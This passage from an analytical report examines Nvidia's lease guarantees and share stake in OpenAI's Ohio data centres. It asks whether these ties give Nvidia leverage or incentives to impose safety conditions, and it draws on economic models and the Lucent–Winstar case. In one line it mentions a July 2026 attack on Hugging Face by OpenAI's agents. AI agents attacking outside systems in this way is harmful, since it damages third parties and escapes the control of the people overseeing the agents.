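By then OpenAI has many other creditors. If each creditor, including Nvidia, receives 25 cents per dollar owed, Nvidia recovers $1.5 billion and loses $4.5 billion. If Nvidia and the landlord are both pursuing OpenAI for the same loss, the contract requires Nvidia to wait until the landlord has been paid in full. Nvidia's OpenAI shares would probably be worth little, because shareholders are paid only after creditors.

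The $20 billion in the example is high for one building, because the cap for all nine buildings is $105 billion, an average of about $11.7 billion each.

The loss depends heavily on what a new tenant would pay. If the new lease were worth only $8 billion, Nvidia would owe $12 billion. Nvidia argued in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, published with the deal, that it could find another customer for the site because so many companies use its chips. But The State of AI, an industry website, points out that Nvidia would need the new tenant just after OpenAI had failed, when lenders would be cautious and other labs might be in trouble too. Nvidia also warned in its filing that it might not find a replacement on acceptable terms.

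The landlord could also sell the building but keep the right to Nvidia's payments. Perera (*Who Pays First*, 2026) found a clause allowing this in both the model contract and the signed guarantee for the first building. The buyer would own a building whose tenant had failed, while the seller collected Nvidia's money. Perera found no evidence that any landlord has done this.

### How the guarantee ends

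The contract lists nine events that would end the guarantee, and Nvidia has blacked out three of them. The other six are:

- OpenAI ends the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- OpenAI or Nvidia pays the landlord's covered loss in full.
- OpenAI provides a bank guarantee or similar protection from a company with a strong credit rating.
- OpenAI reaches the required credit rating itself.
- A replacement tenant or its backer reaches the required rating.
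- Twenty years pass from the start of the lease.

Nvidia and the landlord can also agree to end the guarantee if the landlord decides a building is not worth finishing. Otherwise, Nvidia's risk on each open building falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Universal Asset Owners (2026), a daily briefing for investors, interprets the credit-rating clause to mean that Nvidia is backing OpenAI with its own financial strength until lenders no longer ask for it. The clause would also limit Nvidia's leverage. If OpenAI became creditworthy, Nvidia would lose its rights as guarantor, even though OpenAI might by then be building much more powerful models.

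The requirement to use Nvidia's computing technology at the site lasts for at least 20 years. It is unclear from the visible text whether this requirement ends if the guarantee ends early. If it continues, OpenAI could still have to use Nvidia's chips in Ohio after it no longer needs Nvidia's credit.

Exclusivity makes a refusal by Nvidia to supply chips more serious for OpenAI. At another site, OpenAI might install AMD or Broadcom processors instead, but in Ohio it could be left paying rent for buildings it could not fill. If OpenAI defaulted as a result, Nvidia might have to pay the landlord.

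### What the contract requires of OpenAI

The visible text contains no requirement about how OpenAI trains, tests, secures or releases its AI models. It does contain several terms about the site and the lease:

| Subject | What the visible text requires | What Nvidia has blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | The landlord must promptly tell Nvidia about any default by OpenAI | The time Nvidia has to check a claim |
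| **Security** | OpenAI must protect any equipment at the site that Nvidia owns, and pay for loss or damage | The deadline for paying |
| **Inspection** | Nvidia's staff may enter the site to inspect or remove equipment that Nvidia owns | The notice Nvidia must give, and part of the definition of its equipment |
| **Use of the site** | The site must use Nvidia's computing technology | Part of the description of the technology, and a passage after it |
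| **Changes to the lease** | The landlord and OpenAI need Nvidia's written consent | Two passages about this right |

These terms protect Nvidia's property, sales and money. The security clause, for example, covers damage to a server that Nvidia owns, but not the theft of model weights from it. If OpenAI buys its chips outright, Nvidia may own little equipment at the site, so its right to inspect would cover little.

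Under the visible text, OpenAI has no general duty to report to Nvidia. The only clause on financial statements covers Nvidia's own, which the landlord may request in some circumstances. Nvidia would hear about a missed rent payment, but not necessarily about a dangerous model or a break-in. An incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not by itself trigger any of Nvidia's rights in the visible text.

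Nvidia's right to approve changes to the lease could give it leverage over safety, because few 20-year leases go unchanged. If OpenAI wanted to postpone rent or change its power arrangements, Nvidia could ask for a safety condition in exchange for its consent. But Nvidia would have to wait until OpenAI wanted a change, and it might prefer to ask for money.

A safety condition could still exist in another document. The model contract has signature lines only for Nvidia and the landlord, so OpenAI's main promises are more likely to be in other documents. Nvidia did not attach the lease, or the separate letter agreement that the contract gives as Nvidia's reason for offering the guarantee. Nvidia blacked out the name of the other company in that letter agreement, but the agreement may well be where OpenAI promised to reimburse Nvidia.

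The blacked-out passages could also contain relevant terms. One of the three hidden events that end the guarantee might, in principle, concern OpenAI's conduct. The rule that Nvidia cites at the top of the contract lets it remove only information that it treats as private and that is not material, meaning not important to investors. A right to withdraw a $105 billion guarantee after a safety failure would be hard to call immaterial. However, Nvidia also removed the formula for its main payment, so it seems to apply the rule loosely.

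The published evidence shows that Nvidia negotiated detailed protections for its money and market share, but there is no sign that it asked for anything on safety. The contract gives Nvidia notice of defaults, time to correct them and a veto over changes. The two companies could have attached similar rights to a safety condition.

### What Nvidia earns when OpenAI builds faster

Nvidia expects the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million of its processors in each generation of equipment. It estimates that each generation will bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The lower figure is close to NewStreet's estimate for the 2025 plan.

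Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in its next quarter. At that margin, the first generation of chips would bring a gross profit of roughly $107 billion to $144 billion. Nvidia could therefore earn more from filling the site once than the most it could lose on the guarantees. OpenAI would also replace the chips several times over 20 years if its business did well.

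As with CoreWeave, this comparison makes the deal look better than it is if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. It also assumes that OpenAI can pay for the chips, which the guarantee does not ensure.

The Ohio site is only part of what Nvidia hopes to sell to OpenAI. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, rising to 16 if Nvidia uses its option to support the rest of the site. It estimates that the opportunity "at these levels" is worth roughly $600 billion through 2030.

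Nvidia does not say whether its $600 billion estimate assumes 12 or 16 gigawatts. Reaching that total would take $50 billion per gigawatt at 12 gigawatts, which is more than Nvidia expects in Ohio, but only $37.5 billion at 16. The estimate therefore seems to fit 16 gigawatts better, which would mean that it depends partly on a guarantee Nvidia has not yet given. It also includes plans that OpenAI could still change.

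The three arrangements respond differently when OpenAI speeds up or slows down:

| Arrangement | If OpenAI builds faster | If OpenAI builds more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter of intent, September 2025** | Nvidia invests sooner, receives its shares sooner and sells more chips | Nvidia keeps its cash for longer but receives fewer shares and sells fewer chips |
| **Share purchase, early 2026** | Nvidia sells more chips, and its shares may rise if investors expect OpenAI to profit | Nvidia sells fewer chips, and its shares may fall |
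| **Ohio guarantees, August 2026** | Nvidia sells more chips, but more of the guarantees take effect | Nvidia sells fewer chips, but guarantees for unfinished buildings cost it nothing |

As a guarantor, Nvidia also has some reason to worry that OpenAI will build too much. The full $105 billion is about $25 billion per gigawatt, two and a half times what Nvidia would have invested per gigawatt under the letter of intent.

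A two-month pause for safety tests would hardly affect OpenAI's ability to pay rent over 20 years, but a long halt might leave it earning too little to cover its leases.

### Is this circular financing?

Nvidia raised this question when it announced the Ohio deal and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It compared the guarantee to the way it secures memory and other parts from suppliers. A good site is scarce, it said, so it reserves one early and can then fill it with several generations of its chips.

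On a narrow definition, Nvidia has a good case, because the guarantee gives OpenAI no cash that could return to Nvidia as sales, and OpenAI pays its rent to SB Energy. The $100 billion plan was much closer to the critics' description, because Nvidia would have paid OpenAI as the lab installed Nvidia's chips. The $30 billion share purchase falls in between, since OpenAI can spend the money on chips, staff or anything else.

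But the sales in Ohio still depend on Nvidia's financial support. According to the contract, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Without the guarantee, OpenAI would have needed another backer or another site. OpenAI could also pay some of its rent with money Nvidia paid for OpenAI shares.

Universal Asset Owners describes a different kind of circularity, in the risk, similar to Kisner's double exposure. Nvidia's revenue depends partly on the tenant whose lease it has guaranteed, and the site's value depends on demand for Nvidia's chips, so a slump in demand could also make it harder to find a new tenant. Nvidia's answer about who pays the rent does not address that possibility.

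Nvidia has become more open about financing its customers. Lior Prosor, a venture capitalist quoted by Observer, said that this financing "was implicit" under Huang and that Kress described it more plainly in November. That is a little unfair to Huang, since Nvidia published its defence of the Ohio guarantee while he was in charge. According to ABC Color, Kress said on the November call that Nvidia would prioritise land, power and buildings when considering further financing, but that such deals needed close examination. Other labs may therefore soon negotiate similar guarantees with Nvidia.

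## Does a stake make it more costly to restrict a customer?

A stake makes it more costly for a supplier to restrict a customer, because the supplier bears part of any loss in the customer's value that the restriction causes. For Nvidia and OpenAI, though, this extra cost is small compared with the profit on the chips, so it matters much more whether Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else.

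### Adding up the cost

Suppose Nvidia tells OpenAI that it will deliver the next batch of chips only if OpenAI meets a safety condition. OpenAI may then buy fewer chips, investors may value it lower, and it may find its rent harder to pay. The condition may also prevent an accident that would have cost Nvidia money. The net cost to Nvidia is:

**C = m × R × (1 − r) + s × V + p × L − B**

C compares imposing the condition with selling the chips without it. If C is negative, the condition saves Nvidia money.

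| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption for Nvidia and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **m** | Gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the chips | 75% |
| **R** | Sales to the customer that the supplier loses because of the condition | $35 billion to $47 billion, for one gigawatt |
| **r** | The fraction of those lost sales that the supplier makes to other buyers instead | Anything from 0 to 1 |
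| **s** | The supplier's share of the customer | 3.6% |
| **V** | The fall in the customer's total value | $42 billion, or 5% |
| **p** | The rise in the probability that the customer defaults on payments the supplier has guaranteed | 2 percentage points |
| **L** | The supplier's loss if that default happens | $52.5 billion, half of the $105 billion cap |
| **B** | The supplier's own expected losses that the condition prevents | Zero to begin with |

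The first three money figures are partly based on published numbers. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, and the revenue per gigawatt follows from its estimate for the Ohio site. Observer (2026) reports that Nvidia's $30 billion was part of a funding round that valued OpenAI at $840 billion, which gives a stake of about 3.6%. The true share may be slightly higher, because Nvidia also joined a smaller round in October 2024. V, p and L are guesses, meant to be plausible for a serious restriction.

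The formula uses gross margin instead of revenue because Nvidia wouldn't pay to make chips it didn't sell. It doesn't subtract research and administrative costs, since Nvidia would still have to pay those.

If Nvidia could not resell any of the chips, the loss of one gigawatt of sales would cost it:

- $26 billion to $35 billion of margin (75% of $35 billion to $47 billion)
- $1.5 billion on its shares (3.6% of $42 billion)
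- about $1 billion in expected guarantee payments (2% of $52.5 billion)

The total is $29 billion to $38 billion, and the shares and the guarantee make up less than a tenth of it. On these assumptions, Nvidia would be almost as reluctant to restrict OpenAI even if it had never invested in the company.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The stake matters as much as the chip sales only under extreme assumptions. If OpenAI became worthless, Nvidia would lose $30 billion on its shares, roughly its margin on one gigawatt of chips. A bigger stake would matter more. If Nvidia had invested the full $100 billion of the 2025 plan at a valuation of $840 billion, it would own about 12% of OpenAI and would lose $5 billion if OpenAI's value fell by 5%.

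The expected cost of the guarantee is harder to estimate. If the restriction raised the risk of default by 20 percentage points instead of 2, the expected cost would be $10.5 billion. But the guarantees take effect in stages. With three of the nine buildings open, Nvidia might have a third of the full amount at risk, and the expected cost of a 2-point rise would be $350 million.

Small changes in the margin percentage have little effect on the size of the loss. Kress forecast a margin of 72% to 73% for fiscal year 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. At 72%, the lost margin on a gigawatt would be $25 billion to $34 billion.

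Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers could matter more. Tom's Hardware reports that by the end of October Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion in July. Of that, $203 billion falls in fiscal year 2028. If OpenAI cancelled an order and Nvidia still had to buy the memory for it, Nvidia would save less than the usual 25% of the price. If it saved only 12.5%, its loss on one gigawatt would rise to between $31 billion and $41 billion. Nvidia could reduce this loss by cancelling or rescheduling certain supply agreements, or by using the spare parts in later orders.

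A safety condition would also probably cost Nvidia less than a gigawatt of sales. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would probably cost it no sales, and a two-month wait for test results might only delay them. At a discount rate of 10% a year, receiving about $31 billion of margin two months late would cost Nvidia roughly $500 million. If the wait also lowered OpenAI's value by 1% and raised the default risk by a quarter of a percentage point, Nvidia would lose another $300 million on its shares and $130 million in expected guarantee payments. The stake and guarantee would then account for nearly half of the cost, but the total would be less than $1 billion.

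Nvidia might worry more about losing later orders. OpenAI could accept the condition this time, then buy its next chips from AMD or Broadcom to avoid another one. Nvidia has put the OpenAI opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030, which would bring about $450 billion in gross profit. Even a 5% chance of losing all of that profit would be an expected loss of $22.5 billion, many times the loss on the shares.

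The financing deal reduces this risk in Ohio, where OpenAI cannot move its orders to a competitor. The first generation of chips there would account for a quarter to a third of the $600 billion. OpenAI could still respond to a condition by building more slowly.

### What a chip shortage changes

If other buyers are waiting, Nvidia can refuse one customer and still sell the chips. The table uses $41 billion of lost sales, the middle of Nvidia's range for a gigawatt, and keeps the other assumptions the same.

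| Share of the chips that Nvidia resells | Lost margin | Loss on shares and guarantee | Total cost before any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Half | $15.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $17.9 billion |
| 90% | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| All | $0 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

If Nvidia can resell all the chips, the shares and guarantee make up nearly the whole cost, apart from the trouble of finding another buyer. Nvidia's financial ties are then its main reason not to restrict OpenAI, but they amount to $2.6 billion, less than Nvidia earned in four days of the October quarter. The ties account for most of the cost only when Nvidia can resell more than about 90% of the chips, and the total cost is then small.

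Some evidence suggests that resale was easy in late 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Kress described demand as "far exceeding supply" when she explained why new US export controls on China would not stop Nvidia's growth. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong had accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8% of revenue, in the July quarter. Nvidia expected to lose business there and still raise total revenue to about $130 billion in the next quarter. However, Kress was reassuring investors days after Huang's departure, and she didn't say how many Chinese sales the controls would prevent.

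Nvidia also has more large customers to choose from than it used to. With its July results, Nvidia (2026) said that one lab had driven the construction boom a year earlier, but several were now expanding at once.

Two things could still make resale difficult. A buyer needs a building with enough electricity before it can use the chips, and Nvidia justified the Ohio guarantee by arguing that such sites are scarce. If OpenAI has an empty building and no other lab has space, Nvidia may have to wait for another site to open. The chip shortage may also end before the Ohio buildings are ready, so resale could be harder in 2029 than in 2026.

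A shortage would also reduce the guarantee's cost, because a new tenant would be easy to find if OpenAI defaulted. In a slump, Nvidia's double exposure would raise all these costs together. A restriction that costs Nvidia very little in a shortage could therefore cost it tens of billions of dollars in a slump.

OpenAI would also take a threat to withhold chips more seriously in a shortage, because the chips would be hard to replace. Nvidia could therefore have made a powerful threat at little cost to itself in August 2026, when it signed the Ohio guarantees. The cost of restricting OpenAI does not alone explain why the published terms include no safety condition.

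### Shareholders and guarantors want different things

Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, so it may accept a risk if the possible gain is large enough. It also guarantees OpenAI's leases, and in that role it should prefer caution because the guarantees offer no such gain.

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI can release a new model now or test it for two more months. If it releases the model now and nothing goes wrong, OpenAI's value rises by 20%. If the model causes a serious accident, OpenAI's value falls by 60% and the risk of default on the Ohio leases rises by 30 percentage points. The table shows Nvidia's average gain or loss from early release, compared with waiting.

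| Chance of an accident | Nvidia's shares | Nvidia's guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gain of $3.6 billion | Loss of $1.6 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| 15% | Gain of $2.4 billion | Loss of $2.4 billion | About zero |
| 20% | Gain of $1.2 billion | Loss of $3.2 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

If Nvidia held only the shares, it would favour early release in all three cases. If it had only signed the guarantee, it would always prefer to wait. With both, it would favour early release until the chance of an accident reached about 15%, and then prefer to wait.

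Chip sales can reverse this again. Suppose that early release led OpenAI to buy another tenth of a gigawatt of chips, and that Nvidia could not have sold them elsewhere. The extra $3.1 billion of gross profit would make early release attractive to Nvidia even with a 20% chance of an accident. In a shortage, Nvidia would have sold the chips anyway, so it would gain no extra profit, and the guarantee can make waiting the better choice.

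The guarantee has the strongest effect when a mistake could push the customer into default. If OpenAI had enough cash to pay its rent for many years, even a bad accident might hardly change the risk of default, and Nvidia's incentives would be mostly those of a shareholder and a seller.

The guarantee could also push Nvidia the other way. If OpenAI were short of cash, it might need income from a new model to pay its rent. Nvidia, as guarantor, could then want OpenAI to release the model sooner, even if more testing would make it safer. Nvidia would want more testing only if an accident threatened the rent more than the delay did.

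### Why harm to other people is missing

B counts only the losses that the condition saves the supplier. Suppose a safety failure at OpenAI would halve the company's value and raise the default risk by 20 percentage points. Nvidia would lose $15 billion on its shares and $10.5 billion in expected guarantee payments, a total of $25.5 billion. If Nvidia could resell all its chips, the condition would cost it $2.6 billion and would be worth imposing only if it made the failure at least 10 percentage points less likely.

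A larger stake in OpenAI increases what Nvidia loses when a safety condition delays the company, but also what it saves when the condition prevents a disaster. If Nvidia cared only about its shares, it would want any condition that raised OpenAI's expected value, whether it owned 3.6% of the company or 36%. Other shareholders who judged the risks the same way would agree. A stake therefore does not make Nvidia more reckless than OpenAI's other owners, but it gives Nvidia no reason to care about people whom those owners ignore.

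Suppose a model helps criminals shut down hospital computers, causing $200 billion of harm. A condition that reduced the probability of this attack by one percentage point would be worth $2 billion to the public. B includes none of that $2 billion unless the harm also affects Nvidia.

Liability is one way to give Nvidia a financial reason to impose the condition. If courts made OpenAI compensate every victim, Nvidia would bear 3.6% of the cost through its shares, so the condition would save it about $70 million. The saving would be smaller if OpenAI went bankrupt before paying everyone. A law that made Nvidia itself pay a tenth of the compensation would raise the saving by $200 million.

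Nvidia showed little sign of expecting such claims in 2026. In the notes to its July accounts, it mentioned promises to cover other parties' losses over matters such as tax, defective products and intellectual property. It also described several lawsuits, all brought by shareholders over Nvidia's own conduct rather than over harm caused by a customer's AI model.

A disaster's effect on demand for chips could matter more. If a disaster led governments to stop new data-centre construction for three months, Nvidia could lose up to a quarter's sales of data-centre products. At October's level, that would be about $80 billion of gross profit, so a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of such a halt would be worth $800 million. Both figures would be lower if customers bought the chips after the halt. Because a halt would affect sales to every customer, Nvidia would have a reason to prevent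 disasters even at labs in which it held no shares.

These effects depend on how the public and governments respond. If an accident harms many people but nobody can trace it to a particular model, Nvidia may lose nothing. Nvidia could also lose a lot after an alarming incident that did little damage. B therefore measures Nvidia's loss from an accident, which may be very different from the harm the accident does.

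### What economists say about partial ownership

The formula treats Nvidia's 3.6% as a financial interest only. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) separates financial interest from control in cases where a company buys part of a competitor. If the buyer gains control of the competitor's prices but only a small share of its profits, competition can suffer more than it would under a full merger. In an extreme case, the buyer might stop selling the competitor's product to help its own, because other shareholders would bear most of the loss.

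The same logic applies to a supplier with control over a lab. Suppose Nvidia could make OpenAI do something that lowered the lab's value by $10 billion and brought Nvidia $1 billion of extra chip profit. With a 3.6% stake, Nvidia would lose about $360 million on its shares and gain about $640 million overall. If Nvidia owned all of OpenAI, it would lose $9 billion overall, so it would not do this.

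A chipmaker that controlled a lab through a small stake could also impose a safety condition at little cost to itself. If OpenAI's value fell by $42 billion, Nvidia would bear only $1.5 billion of the loss, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. Whether Nvidia used its control for safety or to sell chips would depend on what it had to gain.

Nvidia does not compete with OpenAI in the way that Salop and O'Brien assume, and its shareholding is too small to give it control by votes alone. Economists also disagree about how much influence a minority shareholding brings. O'Brien (2019) writes in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that it is not settled how ownership turns into control.

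O'Brien writes about common ownership, in which the same investor owns shares in several companies, often competitors. This fits Nvidia quite well, since it has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If a condition on OpenAI sent some of OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, Nvidia would recover part of its loss. At Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion, reported by Observer, a $10 billion investment would buy about 2.6% of the company. If a third of OpenAI's $42 billion loss became a gain for Anthropic, Nvidia would get back nearly $400 million of the $1.5 billion it lost on its OpenAI shares. The public might gain less from the condition, because a dangerous project could move from OpenAI to Anthropic.

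*Partial Vertical Ownership* (Greenlee and Raskovich, 2006) considers a single supplier whose competing customers own some of its shares. A customer that owns 10% of the supplier gets back ten cents of every dollar of profit the supplier makes from it, which works like a small discount. Nvidia's position is close to that of the powerful supplier in this model, but Nvidia owns shares in its customers rather than the other way around.

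*Passive vertical integration and strategic delegation* (2016) explains that in a full merger it does not matter which company bought the other, because the merged company maximises their combined profit. When one company buys only part of the other, the result depends on which one is the buyer and whether the stake brings control.

Nvidia's passive stake in OpenAI gives it a small reason to help OpenAI profit. If Nvidia cut its prices and OpenAI kept the whole saving as profit, Nvidia would recover 3.6 cents of each dollar of the discount through its shares. The stake is therefore a weak incentive to offer a discount, and an equally weak one to tolerate dangerous behaviour by OpenAI.

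When a stake gives the investor influence over its customer, Hunold and Schluetter assume that the customer takes account of the investor's profits, as if it owned part of the investor. OpenAI might then buy more Nvidia chips than it would otherwise choose. On this theory, giving Nvidia more influence over OpenAI could lead to faster building unless Nvidia also had a reason to care about safety. These economic models are about prices and sales, so they cannot show how Nvidia would respond to a dangerous AI model.

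### When the financier has already paid

A financier may threaten to cut off a customer and then find that it would lose less by continuing. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains how this happens in its study of the soft budget constraint, a company's expectation that someone will rescue it when it runs out of money. The term comes from research on socialist economies, where state companies expected the government to cover their losses.

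In the model, a bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. Good projects finish after one period, while poor ones need a second loan before they return anything. Suppose each loan is $1 billion and a poor project eventually returns $1.3 billion.

1. If the bank had known that the project was poor, it would have refused, because it would spend $2 billion to get back $1.3 billion.
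2. The bank lends the first $1 billion and then discovers the problem.
3. If it stops, it loses the whole $1 billion. If it lends again, it loses only $700 million.
4. The bank therefore lends again. The borrower could predict this from the start, so the threat to stop did not deter it.

In the model, the threat can become believable if the first bank has no money left and the borrower needs a second bank. The first bank then has to share the project's return, so it puts less effort into supervision and the project earns less. If the expected return falls to $900 million, nobody will lend the second $1 billion. Owners of poor projects know this and don't ask for the first loan.

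Nvidia has a stronger reason than a bank to keep funding a struggling lab, because some of the money returns as chip sales. Suppose Nvidia gives the lab $1 billion, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia chips that cost $250 million to make. If nobody else wants the chips, Nvidia's net cost is $250 million, so it needs only that much back from the lab to break even, while a bank would need the full $1 billion. In a shortage, Nvidia would also need the full $1 billion, because it could have sold the chips to a customer with its own money.

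Guarantees can have a similar effect even before the guarantor has paid anything. Suppose OpenAI cannot find $5 billion for its rent, and Nvidia could cut the risk of default from 30% to 15% by paying it. That would reduce Nvidia's expected loss by about $7.9 billion, so Nvidia would be better off paying. If Nvidia threatened at the same time to withhold chips over a safety problem, OpenAI would have good reason to doubt the threat. The threat would be least believable when OpenAI was already in financial trouble.

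The theory only partly fits Nvidia's position. Dewatripont and Maskin define a poor project as one that takes too long to pay off, whereas a dangerous AI model may be very profitable. They also assume that the bank can dictate terms to the borrower, but OpenAI has other suppliers and investors. In their model, a borrower faces stricter discipline when it has more than one financier. Amazon and SoftBank invested in OpenAI alongside Nvidia, but Amazon sells computing power and SoftBank backs the developer of the Ohio site, so both, like Nvidia, benefit when OpenAI builds more.

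Writing a cut-off into the contract may not solve the problem. In the model, the bank cannot bind itself to stop lending, because it and the borrower can always renegotiate when both would gain. Nvidia and OpenAI could likewise waive a safety condition once enforcing it became expensive. A threat to enforce the condition would be more believable if a third party had to approve any waiver, or if Nvidia made the threat before committing more money, as it could with its option on the second half of the Ohio site.

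Strict financial discipline could also make labs less safe. Dewatripont and Maskin found that when many small banks supply the money, even capable borrowers avoid slow projects with high returns, because they doubt anyone will provide the second loan such projects need. A lab that spends an extra six months on testing is in a similar position. A financier as large as Nvidia could afford to wait.

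## What did earlier suppliers and lenders do when a customer they financed got into trouble?

Earlier suppliers and lenders either kept a failing customer alive or cut it off, mostly depending on which seemed more likely to protect their own sales or get their money back. None of these cases involved a dangerous product, but they show how much power financiers can have over a customer and how they tend to use it.

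### Lucent and Winstar

Lucent Technologies was the world's largest maker of telephone equipment in 2000. Winstar Communications was a younger American phone company that needed money to build a global broadband network. Judge Sloviter (2009) described their dealings in *In re Winstar Communications*, a decision of the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The facts came from a 21-day trial in a lower court, and on appeal the two sides mainly disputed their legal meaning.

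In October 1998, Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line to pay for equipment and services. Winstar pledged almost everything it owned as security. It also agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges. Nvidia obtained a stricter promise in Ohio, where the site will host almost only Nvidia equipment.

Winstar borrowed from a group of banks in May 2000 and used this and other money to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it opened a new credit line of up to $1 billion at a time, with three covenants:

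- Winstar could spend no more than $1.3 billion a year on capital projects.
- If Winstar owed Lucent more than $500 million, Lucent could send a notice requiring it to refinance the debt. The trial judge compared this to a "financial death knell", because it would reveal how weak Winstar was.
- If the banks lent Winstar more money, Winstar had to use it to repay Lucent.

Lucent wanted to report high revenue each quarter, and Winstar helped by making large last-minute purchases. In the last month of a quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent as in other months, and some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

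The most extreme deal came in September 2000, when Winstar's managers were already complaining that they had run out of money:

1. Lucent proposed to sell Winstar $25 million of software.
2. In less than nine days, the deal grew about fivefold.
3. Winstar ended up paying $135 million, although less than $20 million of the software was of any value to it.
4. Lucent gave Winstar credits that it could use before the bill was due, so Lucent was in effect funding its own sale.
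5. Lucent recorded almost the whole amount as revenue for that quarter.

The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, put the price of this sale at $125 million and charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included it. The SEC (2005) alleged in its complaint that a Winstar officer had signed a document disguising the timing of a side agreement.

These purchases pushed Winstar over both its spending limit and the $500 million threshold. The spending limit failed because the lender that could enforce it also wanted the sales.

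Lucent could now demand refinancing, but it waited until other investors had put in more money. In December, the rival equipment maker Siemens lent Winstar $200 million, and private investors bought $270 million of shares. Winstar asked to keep all or half of the Siemens loan. Lucent threatened to stop lending, and Winstar paid it $188.2 million.

In March 2001, Winstar asked Lucent to lend it about $62 million more to pay for work by a Winstar subsidiary, which was building the network as Lucent's subcontractor. Lucent refused because it had not ordered the work in writing, though it had already paid for about $325 million of similar work, mostly without written orders. Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments and filed for bankruptcy on April 18. It blamed Lucent and sued for $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001).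 Lucent's spokesperson told Tech Monitor that Lucent had given Winstar several payment extensions in the previous week and a half.

The refusal was probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy, because the trial judge found that Winstar was already insolvent in December. Lucent was also in trouble by then. It had lost money in the last quarter of 2000 and needed $6.5 billion of new financing (Los Angeles Times, *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*). This fits Dewatripont and Maskin's model, in which a threat to stop lending becomes more believable when the lender runs short of money. Nvidia could afford to support a failing customer for much longer than Lucent could.

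### Why the court treated Lucent as an insider

The court had to decide whether Lucent could keep the $188.2 million. When an American company goes bankrupt, a trustee can often recover debt payments the company made in the 90 days before it filed. This stops one creditor from taking more than its share. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before filing, too early for the 90-day rule. But the period is a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director of the company.

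Lucent argued that it could be an insider only if it had managed Winstar day to day. The court disagreed, holding that a creditor can be an insider without actual control if it has a close relationship with the company and the two do not deal with each other at arm's length, that is, as independent businesses would.

Lucent had to return the $188.2 million and pay about $62 million for refusing the March bill. The court also ranked Lucent's remaining claims, worth roughly $900 million on paper, behind those of Winstar's other creditors. After losing at trial in 2005, Lucent planned to take a $300 million charge for the case, according to CFO.

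A financier can still be strict under the ruling. Sloviter contrasted Lucent with a bank that had demanded security for its loan and could have shut the borrower down for refusing. That bank was not an insider because it had only used its position to get repaid, whereas Lucent had made Winstar buy things it did not need.

A safety condition falls between these two cases because it is neither a way to collect a debt nor a way to force unnecessary purchases on the customer. A court would probably be more suspicious of a condition that a chipmaker imposed by threatening a struggling customer than of one the customer had accepted in the original contract.

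The ruling still gives a chipmaker a reason to be careful. Suppose a neocloud pays $2 billion of overdue chip bills six months before it goes bankrupt. If a court decided the chipmaker was an insider, the trustee might be able to recover the money.

Lucent's power over its customer came from its loans and its ability to refuse to pay bills, not from shareholder votes. A supplier can therefore gain a great deal of control over a customer without owning any of it. Lucent used that control to raise its reported sales and to get repaid before other creditors.

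### How large were the losses, and is Nvidia in the same position?

Many equipment makers lent money to their customers during the telecoms boom. Lucent committed $5.7 billion of credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Its competitor Nortel had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of that year. Investor Tomasz Tunguz gives $8.1 billion for Lucent and $3.1 billion for Nortel, so the totals depend on the date or what one counts.

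Some of these loans went badly. Nortel had given $150 million of credit to NETtel, a phone company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. By December, the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Even if all of that money had gone to Nortel, it would have recovered only 14 cents per dollar. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among newer local phone companies between 2000 and 2003. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* reported large losses at several suppliers.

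The suppliers then became more cautious. Nortel cut its commitments by about a third in three months, to $2.8 billion at the end of March 2001. Lucent's revenue fell by 26% in the last quarter of 2000, and its finance chief named stricter vendor financing as one reason for the poor results, according to Internet News' *10000 Jobs Cut at Lucent*. A supplier that has relied on credit to make sales loses some of them when it tightens its lending.

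In July 2001, Lucent announced up to 20,000 more job cuts and a restructuring charge of up to $9 billion (Woods, 2001, *Lucent*). Vendor financing was only part of the problem, since Lucent had also fallen behind competitors in optical equipment.

The table compares Lucent with Nvidia, using eWeek's figure for Lucent's credit.

| | Lucent, end of 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quarterly revenue** | $5.8 billion, down 26% in a year | $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier |
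| **Quarterly profit** | A loss | $65.3 billion |
| **Promises to support customers** | $5.7 billion of credit | $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of cloud backstops |
| **Promises compared with quarterly revenue** | About the same | About 1.3 times as large |
| **Exposure to one major customer** | Up to $1 billion for Winstar | Up to $105 billion for OpenAI |

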